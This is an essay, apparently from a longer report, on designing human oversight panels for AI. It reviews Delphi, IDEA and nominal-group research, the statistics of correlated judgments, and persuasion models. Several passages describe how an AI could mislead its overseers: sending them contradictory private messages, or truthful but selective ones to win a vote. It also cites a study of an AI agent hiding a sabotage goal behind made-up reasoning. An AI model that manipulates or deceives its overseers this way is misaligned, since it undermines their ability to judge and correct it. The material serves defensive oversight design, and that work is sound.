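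The advantage appeared only when the answers of three or more groups were combined. The agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of five or ten people's first answers. Discussion made the groups' answers less biased on average, but it also made them differ more from each other, so any one group's answer could still be far from correct. A panel of seven overseers that holds a single discussion therefore shouldn't count on the improvement that Navajas and colleagues found. An organisation with 15 overseers could come closer to it by splitting them into three groups that never meet each other.

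The procedure should probably also let overseers vote privately at the end. The average of participants' private second answers was more accurate overall than the average of the answers they had agreed on together, though this varied by question. The questions were all general knowledge, and nobody was trying to mislead the participants.

Two members of the same team later replaced the people with language models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas put three small models from different companies into a simulated chat room, where they exchanged messages of about seven words. The models had already answered alone, and they now tried to agree. They did this for four tasks:

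- estimating the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar;
- judging whether 100 machine-learning papers deserved acceptance at a conference;
- looking for sabotage in 50 records of another AI's work;
- forecasting results at the 2026 football World Cup.

On all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the same three models' opening answers. The sabotage task is the closest to overseeing an AI. In half the records, the agent had a hidden malicious goal and displayed made-up innocent reasoning, so all the models in a group read the same deceptive text. The models had no trouble with the harmless records, and discussion made them more accurate on 19 of the 25 harmful ones.

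Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested copies on only two of the tasks, the jars and the papers, but the result was the same for all three models. Copies of a model differ slightly in their answers to the same question, but they presumably miss much the same things, so discussion adds little. By analogy, overseers with the same training and briefing would gain less from discussion than a more varied panel.

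On every task except sabotage detection, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. But the best model varied by task, and nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi that includes open discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

1. **Investigate.** Each panellist studies the question and privately gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies within the range.
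2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. Panellists compare evidence, look for reasons why their estimates might be wrong, and sort out any differences in how they have read the question. They do not try to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each panellist gives a second private answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging them.

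In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count at one reef. They divided 76 people into eight groups, which worked by email and discussed their answers for ten days. Of the 58 people who stayed to the end, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate, and the other two slightly less. Participants also gave ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges did so for 69% of the questions before the discussion and 77% after it.

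Some of the biggest improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One panellist had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow, looked at the data again during the discussion, and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Clearing up misunderstandings is a modest benefit, but it would matter to overseers, who may well read an AI's technical proposal in different ways. If they did, the median of their ratings would combine answers to different questions.

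Hemming and colleagues had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from talking rather than from thinking again. Users of the IDEA protocol report other successes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a team that helped develop the protocol, cites accurate predictions of which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, IDEA also did well against prediction markets in early studies.

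### Whether discussion brings conformity back

Discussion lets the most talkative overseer sway the others again, and Asch's experiments with students show how hard it is to contradict a unanimous group. In the bioengineering exercise, which used IDEA, panellists did not seek consensus and their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds, to avoid peer pressure. An overseer on such a panel could appear to agree in the meeting and still rate the plan at 20. The organisation would also have a record of the first ratings, so it could check whether the panel had shifted towards one person's view.

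Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink among their panellists, who tended to stick to their first answers and typically changed only 3 of their 13 best estimates. But the panellists corresponded by email under code names, and overseers who met in person might give way more easily. A secret ballot also doesn't stop people from treating their colleagues' opinions as evidence.

Discussion made almost no difference to accuracy in the most direct test, in which people judged arguments by an AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants read a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers to a question about science or technology. They answered alone, discussed the question for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, and answered again. They were right 63.0% of the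 time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A majority vote of their private answers was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time.

Discussion did not help here, although conformity did no visible harm. This may be because everyone in a group had read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject and, unlike the members of a hidden-profile group, had few facts of their own to contribute. If so, discussion is worth more to a panel whose members have different expertise or access to different documents.

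Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, some of which they had instructed to start from a false belief, and there conformity did a good deal of harm. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, against 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, minority judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave way more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

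AI judges may not conform for the same reasons as people, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a human overseer would give in. They do suggest that requiring judges to agree causes much of the harm, and neither the nominal group technique nor IDEA has that requirement.

### Comparing notes

Another reason for discussion applies only when the AI can send private messages. Suppose it tells the overseer in charge of the budget that the water-testing plan will save money by cutting laboratory jobs, and tells the overseer who represents the staff that nobody will lose their job. Each finds the message convincing and rates the plan at 75, so the contradiction doesn't show in their ratings. They will discover it only if they tell each other what they heard. That discovery would give them grounds to distrust the AI's other claims too.

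This argument is an inference that none of the experiments above tested. Córdova and colleagues ran one version of their experiment in which the AI facilitator wrote to each member privately. Some participants disliked that it "had different responses for every group member" and would have preferred everyone to see the same messages. They objected even though nobody was deceiving them, so overseers with more at stake might well be quicker to object.

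Hidden-profile research suggests that people in a group tend not to mention facts that only they know, so overseers may not share what the AI told them in private unless prompted. A facilitator would do better to have each overseer report in turn what the AI told them, or to circulate the transcripts, than to wait for it to come up in conversation.

Comparing notes also works only against an AI that tells inconsistent stories. If the AI falsely told both overseers that no jobs would be lost, they would find that their accounts matched and would probably trust it more.

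## The case that separation fails when one AI addresses everyone

If an AI makes the same false claim to every overseer, the panel could unanimously reach a wrong answer. Neither keeping the overseers apart nor letting them compare notes is sure to expose the claim. The argument for this view draws on the statistics of correlated judgments and on economic models in which one well-informed party tries to sway many voters. Most of that work is not about overseeing AI, so applying it to overseers is again an inference.

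### How many judges a panel is worth

Averaging ratings works because individual errors partly cancel. The variance of the average of n ratings is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². Suppose that every overseer's errors have variance σ² and that every pair of overseers has an error correlation of ρ. There are then n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. A panel of m independent overseers would have a variance of σ²/m. The two panels are equally informative when

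m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This m is the effective number of judges. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for yes-or-no votes.

| Overseers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Nine overseers are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.2, and to 1.6 if it is 0.6. Recruiting more people soon stops helping because, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula for the effective number to find how many people a study needs. When ρ is 0.2, an organisation would need six overseers to match three independent ones and 16 to match four.

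*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models, from seven model families, that acted as judges. Together they were worth about two independent judges, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. How strongly a shared AI correlates people's errors has to be measured separately.

The effective number describes the accuracy of an average, and a panel that decides by majority vote can be right more often than that number of independent overseers would be. Suppose each of nine overseers is right 70% of the time. On one plan in five, something about the AI's case makes all nine give the same verdict, and on the rest their verdicts are independent. The correlation is then 0.2 and the effective number is only 3.5, but the majority is right about 86% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of five independent overseers. With hundreds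 of overseers the figure approaches 94%. Adding more can't raise it further, because everyone is wrong together on 6% of plans (0.2 × 0.3).

### A shift that everyone shares

Suppose the overseers' own errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the AI's case also makes everyone rate the water-testing plan 10 points too high. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of n overseers' ratings is then √(10² + 15²/n).

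| Overseers | Typical error without the shift | Typical error with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 10.1 |

Going from one overseer to nine still helps a good deal, but going from nine to a hundred takes eleven times as many overseers and removes about one point of error. Using the median doesn't help, because it also rises by 10.

Because the shift leaves the spread of the ratings unchanged, an official is likely to trust the average too much. If nine ratings had a standard deviation of 15, the official would expect their average to be off by about 5 points, when its typical error is really 11.2. Feedback could make this worse. If every overseer moved two-thirds of the way towards the average in a second round, the standard deviation would fall to 5 and the official would expect an error of less than 2 points, but the average and its typical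 error would be unchanged.

In practice, an AI's influence would probably vary, raising the ratings of some plans and lowering those of others. If the shift averaged zero over many plans, with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation between overseers' errors would be 0.31 (100/325), and nine overseers would count as 2.6 independent ones.

### What five acceptances prove

Many panels must accept or reject an argument. Suppose an overseer accepts a sound argument from the AI with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. An acceptance is then three times as likely if the argument is sound. If five overseers decide independently, five acceptances are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely if the argument is sound. If the five always decide alike, their acceptances are only three times as likely, the same as for one overseer.

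The ratio falls steeply even when overseers only occasionally move together. If they do so one time in five and decide independently otherwise, five acceptances favour soundness by about 10.5 to 1. If they do so one time in twenty, the ratio is about 35 to 1. Independent overseers unanimously accept an unsound argument in only about one case in 400, so even a small chance of a shared mistake accounts for most unanimous acceptances of unsound arguments.

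What the official should conclude also depends on how often the AI's arguments are sound. If only one in ten is, five independent acceptances raise the odds that an argument is sound to 27 to 1 in favour, but five overseers who always move together leave them at 3 to 1 against. If 99 in 100 are sound, the odds are 297 to 1 in favour even when the overseers always move together, though the panel has added little because the argument was already very likely to be sound.

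When the AI is right, it can move all the overseers' ratings in the same direction and make them more accurate. Suppose the correct rating for a plan is 80 and the overseers would have given it about 60 by themselves. A sound argument from the AI that raises every rating by 20 brings them all close to the correct one. An organisation that tried to stop overseers from ever agreeing with the AI would lose any useful information the AI has that they lack. But the organisation can't tell from the ratings alone whether a 20-point shift was towards the correct rating or away from it.

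### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical reason for trusting a panel over one person is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine.

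Independence is the weak point of separation, because votes can be dependent even when voters don't influence each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. A secret ballot stops votes from affecting one another but doesn't remove shared causes, such as witnesses everyone heard, concepts everyone learned, or a hot and noisy room. These causes usually make people right or wrong together.

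The common cause that matters most for overseers is shared evidence, which Dietrich and List (2004) model in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They ask what happens if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. If you know that a defendant is guilty and ten jurors in a row vote "not guilty", you would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumptions, you could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

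In Dietrich and List's model, a juror can vote wrongly because they misread the evidence or because the evidence is misleading. Adding jurors reduces the effect of misreading but does not make the evidence less misleading. The jury's chance of being right therefore cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading, however large the jury is. If a court sets the standard of reasonable doubt high enough, even a unanimous jury of any size may be unable to meet it.

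Suppose a perfect reader of the AI's case would judge nine out of ten plans correctly, and each overseer reaches the same verdict as that reader 70% of the time.

| Overseers | Chance of being right if the case is not misleading | Chance of being right if it is misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Nine overseers do better than one overall. But they do worse than one when the AI's case is misleading, because the majority outvotes the few who happened to reach the right answer by misreading it.

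Dietrich and List are concerned with evidence that would mislead even a perfect reader. An AI could produce such evidence without stating anything false, for example by leaving out an unfavorable trial result. *Jury Theorems* covers the broader class of cases in which an ordinary voter is more likely to be wrong than right, such as court cases where witnesses seem honest but lie. This class includes cases where most overseers miss the flaw in an argument.

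Other theorists had already studied juries in which members copy an opinion leader or follow a few schools of thought. According to Dietrich and List, those juries still approach certainty as they grow, provided the votes are not too highly correlated, though they need more members to get there. When jurors share the same evidence, however, their accuracy has a limit that adding members can't raise. Keeping overseers apart deals with copying, but it doesn't raise that limit either.

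### One sender, many voters

In Condorcet's model, nobody tries to influence the voters. Economists have studied what happens when a sender who knows the truth chooses what to tell the voters in order to get a particular result. In these models, which follow Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), the sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages. The voters know the rule and draw the correct probabilistic conclusions from each message. They may vote for something they would reject if they knew the truth, but they never misjudge how trustworthy the sender is.

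*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) models voters choosing between two policies. Which policy is better depends on a fact the voters don't know, though each has some private information about it. Voters differ in how sure they need to be before they support the first policy, and a few will support one side whatever the facts are. If no one tries to persuade the voters, a modern version of Condorcet's theorem implies that a large electorate almost always makes the choice it would have made if everyone had known that fact.

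In a large election, a sender who makes only public messages cannot overturn that informed outcome. A public message changes what everyone believes at the start, but the theorem holds for any starting belief short of certainty, and the voters' own information still decides the result. Private messages that are independent of each other fail too, because they only give each voter another piece of evidence. If the sender correlates the private messages, however, there is an equilibrium in which almost any result is possible, including the wrong policy every time. (An equilibrium is a pattern of voting in which nobody would do better by changing their own vote alone.)

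This happens because a single vote matters only if the others are evenly split, so a strategic voter asks what would be true in that case and votes accordingly. An even split is a clue to what the other voters heard. The sender's information may be good or poor, and a voter whose message seems to favour one of the policies cannot tell which. In the equilibrium that Heese and Lauermann construct, votes are closer when the sender's information is poor. The voter therefore reasons that if her vote matters, her message is probably unreliable, and she may vote against the policy it seems to favour. When enough voters reason this way, they can defeat a policy that their messages correctly favoured. Public messages prevent this reasoning because everyone knows what everyone else heard.

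The theorem is about very large electorates, but Heese and Lauermann also work out an example with 11 voters, a plausible size for an expert panel. The sender's favoured policy is right only a third of the time, and each voter's private information is correct two-thirds of the time. The policy still passes with more than 93% probability.

### Whether overseers are like these voters

The result about public messages rests on assumptions that real overseers may not meet. The voters in Heese and Lauermann's model know how the sender chooses messages, so if an AI habitually oversold its plans by 10 points, they would subtract 10. Real overseers may not know that the AI oversells, or by how much. A message that everybody reads can then cause the shared shift described above, without the AI having to correlate messages across overseers. The theorem also requires a large number of voters, each with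 independent information, and a panel of seven who all work from the AI's briefing meets neither condition.

The result about private messages depends on strategic voting. An overseer asked for an honest private rating may never think about what an even split would mean. Heese and Lauermann accept that only some real voters reason strategically, and they give a second example in which 40% of voters are "sincere", meaning that they vote on their own information as if deciding alone. With 199 voters, the sender still succeeds almost every time. A panel of only sincere overseers would be immune to this trick, but other models show that it would not be immune to private messages in general.

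The same messages also permit another equilibrium, in which the electorate decides as well as if it knew the truth, so the theorem shows that a sender can succeed but not whether one would. Heese and Lauermann offer reasons to take the bad equilibrium seriously. In it, voters who receive informative messages need only follow a simple reading of them, and their best response changes little if other voters behave slightly differently. The good equilibrium is more demanding because those voters have to take account of everyone else's preferences. Overseers have an advantage over a national electorate because there are few of them, they mostly want the same thing, and they could agree beforehand how to treat what the AI tells them.

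The sender in this model needs almost no commitment, which weakens the more promising objection that no AI publishes a binding rule for what it will tell people. Voters need only think there is a small chance that the sender is bound by its announced rule, and that chance can shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. An AI might come close to this without anyone intending it. Overseers who have read hundreds of its earlier messages and checked how they turned out have a fair idea of its policy, even though nothing obliges the AI to keep to it.

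The AI also wouldn't have to know much about the overseers. The same set of messages works whatever the voters' preferences and private information are, and under most voting rules that require more than a simple majority. The sender doesn't have to know the whole truth. In a simple version of the model, it only has to be as well informed as two voters combined, which should be easy for an AI that knows a subject better than its overseers do.

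In Heese and Lauermann's model, voters cannot talk to each other. Heese and Lauermann acknowledge that members of a small committee can, and that this may constrain the sender. They doubt that it would remove the problem if members want different things, because members would then choose what to tell their colleagues in order to influence the result. Overseers with a common aim have less reason to withhold information. If they all read every message the AI sent to any of them, the messages are in effect public, and the sender's method of persuasion no longer works.

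*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a sender has several channels, each reaching some of the receivers, the overlap limits the sender only where one receiver sees everything that another sees. Suppose an AI writes three documents and gives each of three overseers a different pair. Any two overseers have one document in common, but nobody sees everything that a colleague sees. In theory, the AI can then do as well as if it had written to each of them privately. The proof uses techniques similar to those that cryptographers use to divide a secret among several people. An AI would have to plan with unusual care to exploit this, so the practical lesson is probably just that overseers who compare a few extracts have not made the AI's messages public.

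Heese and Lauermann observe that people are often unsure about the quality of what others have heard, for example on social media, and that this uncertainty can distort a vote even if nobody planned it. An AI might create similar uncertainty by accident if the quality of its answers varied with how each overseer phrased a question.

### When the voters know nothing of their own

Heese and Lauermann's voters resist public messages because they have information of their own. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when voters have none. Three voters choose between a candidate and a rival. The candidate's position is A, B or C, and the voters think all three equally likely. When the candidate wins, the first voter gains 1 point if the position is A and loses 1 point if it is B or C. The second voter gains or loses in the same way for B, and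 the third for C. If the rival wins, each voter loses a quarter of a point, whatever the candidate's position.

With no information, each voter expects to lose a third of a point from the candidate, so all three choose the rival. If they knew the candidate's position, two of the three would still choose the rival. But suppose the position is A and the sender truthfully tells everyone that it is not B. A and C are now equally likely, so the voters who like A and C expect to break even with the candidate, and both vote for the candidate. Whatever the position is, the sender can make the candidate win by truthfully telling all three voters that it is not one of the other two.

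Overseers who represent different interests and know a plan only through the AI are in a similar position. An AI could tell them that the savings from new water tests will go either to the laboratories or to the repair crews, not to the central budget. The overseers for the laboratories and the crews might then both vote for the plan, although only one group will get the money.

Private messages can still make a great difference to voters with no information of their own. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely possibilities. One pair of voters wants the sender's candidate only under the first possibility, another pair only under the second, and another only under the third. The seventh voter always wants the candidate, who needs four votes. A public message wins over a pair only if it makes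 them at least two-thirds sure that their possibility is the true one. It cannot do that for two pairs at once, so the candidate gets at most three votes and never wins. With private messages, members of different pairs can be confident of different possibilities at the same time, and the candidate always wins, even though all the voters are sincere.

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In Wang's model, a company wants a committee to approve its drug. The company chooses how to test the drug and must report the results truthfully. It can show the results to the whole committee, or run a separate test for each member and show the result to that member alone. It never does better with separate tests, and often does worse. A member who sees a good result knows that her vote matters only if some of the others saw bad ones, so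 she becomes more sceptical. Separate tests also allow equilibria in which the drug is never approved, because enough members vote against it whatever they see.

The difference is that Wang's private messages are independent, since chance alone decides which member sees which result. A sender who can coordinate her messages never does worse with private channels than with a public one, because she can send everyone the same message. An AI that talks to every overseer can coordinate what it tells them, so Wang's result would be a poor reason to let it speak to each overseer alone. The result does suggest that isolation protects overseers quite well when each has separate evidence.

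Voting rules matter too. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) considers a chief executive who wants shareholders to approve a takeover. The shareholders think the deal has a one-in-three chance of being profitable, and they vote for it if they come to think the chance is at least one half. If the chief executive speaks publicly, a message can win approval only if the deal is profitable at least half the times that message is sent. At most one bad deal can then be approved for every good one, and since a third of deals are good, at most two-thirds are approved.

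Now suppose five shareholders vote on the deal, one with three votes and four with one each, and it needs four of the seven votes to pass. With private messages, the chief executive can get it through in 11 cases out of 12. Each shareholder's favourable messages still have to be right half the time. But a bad deal needs only four votes, and the chief executive can mislead different shareholders on different occasions, so no shareholder is misled often enough to stop believing the messages. If the largest shareholder buys one more vote, no deal can pass without that person's support, and the figure falls back to two-thirds.

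Kerman and Tenev proved more generally that a sender facing sincere voters can do no better than public messages if and only if somebody has a veto. With strategic voters, private messages are often better for the sender, though public ones can be best even when nobody has a veto. A unanimity rule gives every voter a veto. By analogy, an AI facing a panel of sincere overseers would gain nothing from telling them different things if one of them could block its plan. But it could still persuade the overseer with the veto. In the takeover example, half of the unprofitable deals go through even when somebody has a veto.

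## Do the procedures make forecasts more accurate?

Delphi and the nominal group technique would be of little use against a persuasive AI unless they improved people's judgments when nobody was trying to mislead them. Researchers have mostly tested this with forecasts and factual estimates, because these can be checked against the right answer.

To justify a second round or a meeting, a procedure has to produce more accurate forecasts than a statistical group, which needs only one private answer from each person. Comparing a panel with its typical member is too easy a test, since averaging cancels some of the errors and almost any panel will do better.

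### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer questions from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They wanted questions to which nobody knew the answer but about which everybody knew something relevant. The experiments (ten in Dalkey's summary, eleven in his main text) used 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, and a typical session had 20 questions. The students could not look anything up, but between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of their group's last answers.

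Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so there was a lot of error for averaging to cancel. Dalkey drew random groups of different sizes from the pool of answers and found that the error of the median kept falling as the groups grew, up to 29, the largest size he tried.

A second round improved accuracy somewhat further. The table shows on how many questions a group's median moved closer to the truth, stayed the same, or moved further away.

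| Between one answer and the next, the students | Closer | Same | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| saw the median and quartiles (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| waited a day and got no feedback (one group) | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| waited half an hour and got no feedback (one group) | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| discussed the question, having already seen the median (one group) | 9 | 3 | 8 |

When a median changed after feedback, it improved 64% of the time, and in every group at least as many medians improved as got worse. But the improvements were small, partly because many of the first medians were already close to the truth. Dalkey called the improvements "not particularly impressive".

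Without feedback, the students' medians did not improve. Dalkey added that both groups improved when they got feedback in a third round, but only one did. The group that had waited half an hour improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the group that had waited a day improved on six and got worse on six. Two groups and 40 questions are not much evidence that feedback made the difference. Later experiments do point the same way, however, since simply reconsidering did very little to improve the estimates of the crowd that Navajas and colleagues studied in Buenos Aires, or of the control group in the 2017 network experiment by Becker and his co-authors.

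Feeding back reasons as well as numbers did not help. In one experiment, students whose second-round answers fell outside the interquartile range had to explain them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. The students' answers became no more accurate than those of a control group that saw only numbers. In another experiment that included reasons, answers were best in the second round and then got worse, though Dalkey could not tell whether the reasons caused the decline.

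This result weakens the case for Delphi as a way for panellists to exchange arguments, although the students had only opinions to exchange. Dalkey noted that he had run no experiments in which panellists received hard information, and that such information might work differently. An overseer who reports that an AI's cost estimate counts the same item twice gives colleagues a claim they can check, unlike a student guessing about telephones in Africa.

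Changing the form of the question was more promising. One group of 30 students gave three figures for each question: a middle estimate, a low figure that they thought the truth had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 25% chance of exceeding. After feedback, the group's median improved on ten questions and got worse on one, the best result in the series. But this experiment had no control group, and in a similar experiment that had one, the advantage was not statistically significant.

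Dalkey also asked students to rate their own competence or confidence on each question. A group's average rating predicted fairly well which questions the group would get right, and did so better when combined with the spread of the answers. Individual ratings did not help identify the group's best members. An organisation could use average ratings to decide which of a panel's answers to trust. But if an AI's argument made every overseer more confident, the average would rise whether or not the argument was sound. The measure is therefore probably least reliable when the AI is persuasive, which is when the organisation would most need it.

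### Comparisons with discussion

In Dalkey's small comparison, Delphi beat group discussion on 13 questions and lost on 7. The discussions were more orderly than most meetings. Each group picked a leader at random, listed everything its members knew, worked out the answer in several ways, and only then tried to agree. So Delphi might have won by more against an ordinary committee.

In a second experiment, 23 students answered alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in seven groups of three and one pair, and gave a third private answer. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and made it worse on four. Discussion improved it on nine and made it worse on eight, so discussion made little difference overall.

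Dalkey gave more weight to Campbell's dissertation, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices over a short period. Some used Delphi and the others used any method they liked, including talking freely. After four rounds, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on 2. This margin is much clearer than Dalkey's own, and the task was real forecasting. However, the 13 successes are weaker evidence than 13 unrelated ones would be, because economic indices tend to rise and fall together, and a panel that guessed the economy's general direction correctly could be more accurate on several of them at once.

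Campbell then brought each team together to discuss four or five of the indices and agree on an answer. The teams that had used Delphi made seven of their nine forecasts worse, while the teams that had been talking all along improved six of their nine. Dalkey concluded from the three experiments that discussion usually makes group estimates worse, but the results don't fully support this. The Delphi teams may have had little left to gain from discussion. Navajas and colleagues later found large gains from short discussions, using questions much like Dalkey's.

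### Counting the studies

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the existing experiments and counted how often each method had been more accurate.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique. In a later summary, they counted one tie between Delphi and interacting groups. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) re-examined the comparisons with interacting groups (the second row) and excluded two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical tasks, which left three studies in Delphi's favour, one against, and two ties.

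If Delphi were no better than the other methods and each study with a winner were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 out of 14 less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the first row. It would win at least 5 out of 6 about 11% of the time and at least 3 out of 4 about 31%. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is much weaker than the evidence that it beats simple averaging. These figures also assume that researchers were as ready to publish disappointing results as good ones, which nobody can check from the counts.

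Even a lopsided count of studies is very weak evidence of how large the benefit is. Suppose that a statistical group is off by 10 points on average in 14 studies, and that Delphi reduces the error to 9.8 points in 12 of them and raises it to 10.2 in the other two. The count would be 12 to 2, just as it would be if Delphi had halved the error in those 12 studies. An organisation would pay for three rounds of questionnaires in the second case, but probably not in the first. In Dalkey's experiments, for example, feedback improved far more medians than it harmed but did not improve them by much.

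Counting also gives a study of ten students the same weight as one of three hundred, and it treats quite different procedures as the same. Armstrong (1999), who introduced the review, pointed out that there were few validation studies and that many did not describe the relevant conditions. This makes it hard to tell which parts of Delphi improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright thought that laboratory versions differed so much from the original method, for instance in the panellists' expertise and the type of feedback, that a properly run Delphi might do better than the counts suggest. That is possible, but researchers had not yet run the experiments needed to test it.

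### A study that went the other way

Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, compared both procedures with people working alone. They gave 324 undergraduates four problems, such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. Everyone made three estimates. Between estimates, members of nominal groups discussed their answers, Delphi panellists received each other's answers and reasons in writing, and the rest reconsidered the problem alone. The researchers used the mean of each group's estimates as its answer.

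Averages of people who had worked alone were at least as accurate as the answers from either procedure. The nominal groups' errors were significantly larger than those of the Delphi panels and the people working alone, which did not differ significantly from each other. Yet members of the nominal groups thought most highly of their procedure.

Some participants tried to sway the others by claiming expertise, such as having taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. Boje and Murnighan suspected that such claims made people more confident even when the information was wrong. Over the rounds, members of the Delphi and nominal groups did become more confident while their groups' overestimates grew. This is limited evidence of groupthink, because people working alone also became more confident, and the decline in accuracy was no longer significant when the researchers measured the size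 of the errors regardless of direction.

Two of the four problems came from a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson, Delbecq and others, in which nominal groups were more accurate than both Delphi panels and ordinary discussion groups. Both problems asked people to estimate how likely it was that someone of a given height or weight was male. The nominal group technique therefore came first in this experiment and last in another study that used some of the same problems. Boje and Murnighan thought that a factor nobody had considered might explain the contradictory results.

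### Four methods side by side

In one of the more careful comparisons, Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups used each of four methods. The first was an ordinary meeting in which members had to agree on an answer. The second was a version of the nominal group technique that followed the "estimate, talk, estimate" order. The third was a two-round Delphi in which panellists could send comments through a computer. The fourth was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to the right answer and the final price is the group's estimate.

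Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages. One was the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The researchers paid extra to the most accurate groups or, in the markets, to the best individual traders.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Meetings | 7.21 |

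The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant overall. Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two of the ten questions and never significantly worse. Nominal groups were better on one question and worse on another, and prediction markets were worse on three.

Armstrong had previously advised organisations to avoid face-to-face meetings, and none of the eight experts he and Graefe consulted beforehand expected meetings to beat any of the other methods. The researchers expected the structured methods to do better, which makes their finding of no clear advantage more credible. However, Delphi's average error was 22% lower than the meetings'. An improvement that large would matter to an organisation, but 11 groups per method are too few to show whether it was real.

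Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than a simple average of the same people's first estimates. Part of this advantage may have arisen because Graefe and Armstrong compared the median of the second-round answers with the mean of the first-round ones, and a mean is more sensitive to extreme guesses.

The setting also favored meetings, as Graefe and Armstrong acknowledged. The students had no bosses in the room, and they had much the same general knowledge, so the groups didn't need to draw out facts that only one member knew. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better among experts with different information and different ranks. A panel of overseers that includes a department head and several of her staff would need a private ballot more than these students did.

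### Teams in forecasting tournaments

Laboratory groups answer in an hour from memory, whereas people in forecasting tournaments can work on a question for months and look up whatever they like, much as overseers of an AI might. In the best-known tournament, a US intelligence research agency had teams of researchers compete to forecast world events most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to lead, recruited thousands of amateurs and won.

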